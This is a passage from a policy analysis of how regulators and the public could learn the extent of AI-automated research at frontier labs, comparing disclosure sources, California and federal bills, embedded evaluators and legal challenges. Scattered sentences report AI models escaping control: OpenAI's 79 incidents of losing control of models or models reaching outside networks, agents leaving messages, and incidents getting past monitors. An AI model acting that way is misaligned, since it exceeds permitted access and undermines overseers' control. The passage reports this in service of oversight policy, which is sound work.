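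Developers will probably keep publishing system cards, because they can meet SB 53's transparency report requirement by including the required information in one. But they include the estimates of research speed voluntarily, and they don't have to publish a card for a model they use only internally.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can compel companies to provide information. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People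 at other AI companies received similar demands.

The FTC was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power is well suited to checking whether a company's safety claims match its records, and incident documents could show how much people review agents' work and what has gone wrong. The agency would have less reason to ask what share of research AI does, unless a company had misled customers about it.

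The public has learned almost nothing about research automation from the inquiry so far. Material that companies hand over in an FTC investigation is generally confidential, though some can become public later through a lawsuit or settlement. The agency also bases its demands on particular suspicions, so they can't replace regular reporting. Congress could go further by issuing its own subpoena and publishing what it receives. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report.

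### Which sources are likely to last?

The table compares what the public learned from each source, referring to the seven facts by their numbers in the opening section. It leaves out Anthropic's September figures on AI's share of the work and on human review, which the company also published voluntarily.

| Source | Who decided what to disclose | Facts the public learned | How late | Can outsiders count on it again? |
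|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Speed-up (3); unreleased models and their abilities (1 and 4), in part | A week after the work ended, but a year after the acceleration began | Only while Anthropic grants access |
| August risk report | Anthropic | Unreleased models (1), share of code (2) and speed-up (3), all in part | A month | Anthropic's policy promises regular reports, but not these figures |
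| Securities filing | Anthropic, under threat of liability | Speed-up (3), only as a threshold met | Little delay, because it included a forecast | Yes, if the company sells shares to the public and the fact is material |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | Indirect evidence of speed-up (3) | Many months for the start of the change | No |
| System cards | The developer | Research ability (4), sometimes speed-up (3) | Usually after a period of internal use | The cards, yes; the research figures, no |
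| FTC demands | The FTC, within confidentiality rules | None so far | Unknown | Only if the agency investigates, and publication is uncertain |

None of these sources shows how much computing power goes to research that AI runs (fact 6). Anthropic's prospectus listed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to Rijo, but the total does not show whether people or AI design the experiments. Permissions (fact 5) are almost as hard to see from outside, because METR's published conclusions are more about what AI can do alone than what the company lets it do.

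METR looks likely to carry out further assessments, at least at Anthropic. The company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Chan and Huamani, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea too.

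Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR inside access for a different purpose. They joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it identified, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Assessing research speed would require more sensitive material from these companies, such as training methods and forecasts, and they have made no comparable disclosure of it.

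## Which changes to the law would reveal more, and what are the objections?

In late 2026, reformers in California and Washington began asking for information about research automation itself, which existing laws do not cover. California's Government Operations Agency called for this information in a report on 18 November, and on 7 December state legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, that would require some of it. Neither bill is law yet, and Congress has not passed any of the federal bills on the subject.

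### California's plans

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the agency's report, which Newsom ordered in September after the summer's break-ins. The agency wants the state to set baseline standards for AI companies and to require independent testing during training, development and deployment, which should include the months when only staff use a model. It also wants wider incident reporting, transparency into automated AI research, and power to cap recursive self-improvement. The cap might reveal more than the general call for transparency, because the state would have to measure whatever it limited.

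AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Its author is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing on the break-ins. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) and to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would make these changes:

- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before they use it internally, as well as before release. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment but doesn't directly require one.
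- Recursive self-improvement would count as a catastrophic risk, so an assessment could no longer ignore it.
- A large frontier developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A lab that lives on investors' money and sells nothing would therefore have the same duties as Anthropic or OpenAI. The computing threshold for a frontier model would fall to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses.
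- Loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer would become reportable within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside large developers, and Cal OES could order a company to disclose information relevant to an incident.

How much this would reveal depends on how the final text defines recursive self-improvement. Newsom's office describes it as a model designing its own successor without human input. That definition would exclude nearly all of today's research automation, since people still take part in all the work that Anthropic has measured. A company where AI did 95 percent of the research could say it had not reached recursive self-improvement, although it would presumably still have to assess how close it was.

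SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, which independent evaluators would verify, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the categories of use as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Outsiders would then know how much computing power goes to research, but not how much of that research AI directs, because an experiment falls into the same category whether a person or an agent designed it.

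The bill would also cap computing power. Focal News describes a limit on the share of computing power used for recursive self-improvement, while Mowshowitz describes limits on AI research and development as a whole. The narrower cap would reveal more, because nobody could enforce it without a separate figure for the computing power used in AI-run research. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. To check that they had waited, the state would need to know which unreleased models existed and when staff began using them. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report either.

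Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Before imposing limits, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta supports both bills, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed at least one of them. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AB 1 looks more likely than the other bill to pass in roughly its present form, because it builds on an existing law and does not restrict the speed of research.

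### Bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws. Under the July 2026 version, as Fist and colleagues describe it, developers would send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of "an assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use. This wording is a little stronger than California's because it implies that the company must have made an assessment. Developers would also have to explain in a public framework how they review risks before using a model internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties would require developers to report specifically on research automation.

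The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require a report on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the model must have done so "when unprompted", and research agents normally work on instructions. A company could argue that an agent which ran a hundred experiments because an engineer asked it to did not meet this condition. Deleting "when unprompted" would make the clause much more useful.

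Two newer proposals rely more on government testing. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government would probably see test results before the public did, but the requirement would not cover models that developers don't release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept growing at the rate METR measured in November, it would increase 32-fold in that time.

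Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients that it expects more congressional oversight of AI.

### What research groups propose

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would leave most of the useful figures to voluntary disclosure. They want companies to publish measurements of research automation, including how much of a model's improvement came from larger training runs, better algorithms and better data. They point out that OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training details in 2020. They think legal duties of public disclosure should focus on risk management. They want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require transparency about risk frameworks, incidents and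 the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

The voluntary part is the weak one. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they make match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice will probably publish less. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies largely neglect even basic safety practices because they will not risk falling behind.

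In their Georgetown workshop report, Toner and colleagues call for more systematic collection of existing indicators and for work on new ones. They describe several policy options, and their case does not depend on any one law. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation made a more definite proposal that firms should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

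California could also learn more from its existing law. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote treats SB 53 primarily as a way to gather evidence for the next law, because policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early and may act too late if they wait. The report says that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. Cal OES could act on some of this now, for instance by publishing a model framework with a section on research automation, though it could not force anyone to use it.

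The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California agency report | Transparency into automated research; independent testing at every stage | Recommendations, published 18 November |
| AB 1 | Assessments before internal use that cover recursive self-improvement; faster incident reports; evaluators inside companies | Bill, introduced 7 December |
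| SB 27 | Public monthly figures on the division of computing power, with outside verification | Bill, introduced 7 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Confidential federal summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Bill, introduced in July and since revised |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report when an internal model can automate AI research | Bill, introduced in June |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Proposed; not law |
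| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Disclosure of how firms use AI to develop models | Policy proposal, October |
| Institute for Progress | Voluntary figures on automation; legal duties on risk management | Recommendations, August |
| Georgetown workshop | Systematic collection of indicators | Policy options, January |
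| Carnegie report | Better use of SB 53 | Advice to the state, November |

### Measurements on a schedule

Under a law of this kind, the legislature or an agency chooses the quantities companies must report, says how to calculate them and sets the reporting dates. SB 27 does this for computing power. A fuller version might require each company to list every month the models its staff use and when staff began using each one. The company could also grade a random sample of research tasks on a fixed scale for how much of the work AI did, and report the average. It could add what share of experiments AI designed and what share of AI-written code a person read.

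Scheduled measurements would close the largest gap in the present laws, which let a company leave out automation if it considers the risk low. The company would have to report the figure every month, whatever it thought of the risk. Monthly reports would also have shown trends, such as whether Claude's share of Anthropic's research climbed steadily during 2026 or jumped when a new model arrived.

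The federal government has tried something similar. Fist and colleagues write that in January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to collect information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, but it never finalised the rule.

The main objection to publishing such figures is that they could help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical measurements. For figures about a single company, they argue that the public interest outweighs the commercial cost, though they would keep some breakthroughs secret.

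Publishing the share of work that AI does would reveal little about a company's methods. A rival who reads "26 percent" learns how far Anthropic has got but not how to get there. Computing power is more sensitive, because a rival could use the amounts to estimate the size of the next training run. SB 27 could reduce this problem by requiring only percentages to be published and leaving the totals with the verifier. But a company that sees a competitor pulling ahead every month may still hurry to automate more of its own research. Confidential reports would avoid that, but only because the public wouldn't see them either.

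Measurements of the speed-up also conflict. Fist and colleagues note that in August, Anthropic's own tests showed its newest models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. If a law required one official speed-up figure, that figure would depend heavily on the method used. It would be better to require the underlying counts and let outsiders debate what they mean. Toner and colleagues likewise conclude that better access to indicators would be valuable even if it doesn't settle the larger argument.

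Gaming becomes a serious problem when a reported number also restricts the company. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee known as Roon told followers that AB 1 seemed good but worried about SB 27's caps on fractions of computing power. A company could meet such a cap without doing any less research. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for research, 10 for risk mitigation and 40 for customers, and the state then caps research at 40 percent. The company can relabel 10 units of borderline experiments as risk mitigation, or it can add 25 units for customers, so that research is 50 out of 125.

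A verifier might catch the relabelling, but the extra customer capacity would be legal. This is a stronger argument against the cap than against the report, because the monthly figures would at least show the growth in customer computing if the totals were available.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is better than detailed rules because the technology changes faster than such rules can. This argument favours reports over caps, but a list of required measurements can also go out of date. If a legislature had written Anthropic's clearest tests into law, it would now be collecting useless scores, because the company's models have reached the top of the scale. ARI wants a federal agency to have authority to start setting formal standards, which would let the agency replace an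 outdated measure without a new act of Congress.

### Reports when a company crosses a trigger

A trigger is an event that obliges a company to report or assess, regardless of the date. Under AB 1, the start of internal use would trigger a risk assessment, and a loss-of-control incident would trigger a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act would add a model's ability to automate research as a trigger. Fist and colleagues go further and suggest deciding in advance which automated research would be dangerous, so that companies that crossed a threshold would move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

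The state would get more current information if specific events triggered reports. Under SB 53, a developer can start using a model the day after one quarterly filing and use it for three months of research before the next. Requiring a report on the day the developer starts using the model would close that gap. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, developers must make the assessment even earlier, before internal use, but this would help the state only if it also received the result promptly.

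Some quantities make poor triggers for a reporting duty. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much with the method that a duty to report at a doubling would have applied under some methods and not others. A company could choose the method that let it delay reporting. It has less room to argue about whether engineers have started using a new model, or whether agents may now launch training runs without approval, because access logs and permission settings show the date of both. For research automation, a legislature would do better to list changes in permissions than to write "material acceleration" and rely on companies to measure it honestly.

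Cal OES has defended a narrow duty to report incidents, and it is fair to worry that the office could be overloaded with reports. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks, according to Focal News. If even half of those had met AB 1's definition, OpenAI alone would have sent about 40 reports to an office that planned to have two people for this work.

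The reports could become routine paperwork, as companies learn which phrases satisfy the office and officials learn to skim. The Carnegie report's point about sorting incidents applies here, because a short form for harmless events and a full one for anything that got past a monitor would let a small staff read the full reports closely. Another objection is that a company may know only that something odd happened after 24 hours. OpenAI took weeks to understand the messages its agents had left in May. AB 1's emergency orders might help, because Cal OES could demand more information once the facts were clearer.

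### Evaluators with access to internal data

The third approach is to send an evaluator into the company. She could draw the sample of research tasks herself, recalculate the AI-led share, read the logs of what agents did, and ask engineers why they approved the agents' work. She could also compare the private and public versions of a risk report. METR did roughly this at Anthropic, by invitation.

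AB 1 would require large developers to provide such access. An evaluator assigned by the state would also have less to fear than METR from criticising a company's redactions, provided the company can't have her replaced. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to model development.

Two recent California laws provide some of the institutions that embedded evaluation would need. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The yearly audits in Illinois will also give outsiders access, but those auditors check whether a company kept its promises. An embedded evaluator could notice that agents had taken over most of the research even if the company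 had never promised to track their share of it.

Trade secrets are the obvious difficulty, since an evaluator would see far more than a confidential summary contains. The usual answer is to let the evaluator publish only conclusions, as Anthropic recommends. But Ajeya Cotra objects that auditors in this field lack settled standards, and that applies to a state appointee as much as to METR. California could partly address her objection by requiring evaluators to publish their methods and a range for each estimate, even when the inputs stay secret.

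Finding qualified evaluators may be harder than protecting the labs' secrets. Placing a permanent team the size of METR's at each of SB 27's five labs would take 12 or 13 specialists, and most people with the right skills can earn more at the labs. Fist and colleagues want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, partly so it can station people inside companies. Becker has said nobody yet knows what independent evaluation under SB 27 will cost.

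Mowshowitz expects critics to call the California bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms use against smaller rivals. He answers that the bills' serious restrictions fall only on frontier labs. This answer is convincing for SB 27 if it covers just five companies. It is less convincing for AB 1 because that bill's lower computing threshold will bring in more developers, though the evaluators would go only to those that spend over $100 million a year.

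### Conflicting laws and court challenges

A company can now write nearly the same summary for California, New York and Illinois. AB 1 would end some of that uniformity by giving California a lower computing threshold, a different test for a large developer and a wider definition of catastrophic risk. Representative Ro Khanna has argued that regulation of this kind should be federal. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

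Reporting laws conflict less than they might seem to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules repeatedly use the same four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A company can usually satisfy several reporting laws by meeting the strictest one. If two states capped research computing at different levels, however, the lower cap would in effect apply in both.

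Federal law is a bigger threat to the new information, because Congress can override state law. If Congress passed an act modelled on the July version of the FRONTIER Act and also barred stronger state rules, confidential summaries in Washington would replace SB 27's public monthly figures. Newsom wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Transformer reports that none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so for now the danger comes from future bills. President Trump took another route in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of a federal law is no longer a credible reason for states to wait.

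Companies could also sue, and technology firms have already won rulings against California over compelled reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a law that made large platforms tell the state how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A federal appeals court held that this duty probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, because it forced companies to express views on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court reached a similar conclusion about a law that made businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful material.

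These rulings may threaten risk assessments more than measurements. The percentage of computing power that goes to research is a fact, like the figures companies already file on emissions or injuries. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly an opinion, so AB 1's assessments, and perhaps SB 53's existing summaries, look more open to challenge than SB 27's monthly numbers. California could answer that a technical judgement about weapons or cyberattacks is unlike a position on hate speech, and that its interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger.

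Trade secrets raise a separate constitutional issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a guarantee of confidentiality. California could therefore owe compensation if it published summaries that companies had filed in confidence under SB 53. Companies would have a weaker claim under a new law that made clear from the start which figures would be public, which is a good reason to specify those figures in the bill rather than leave the decision to Cal OES.
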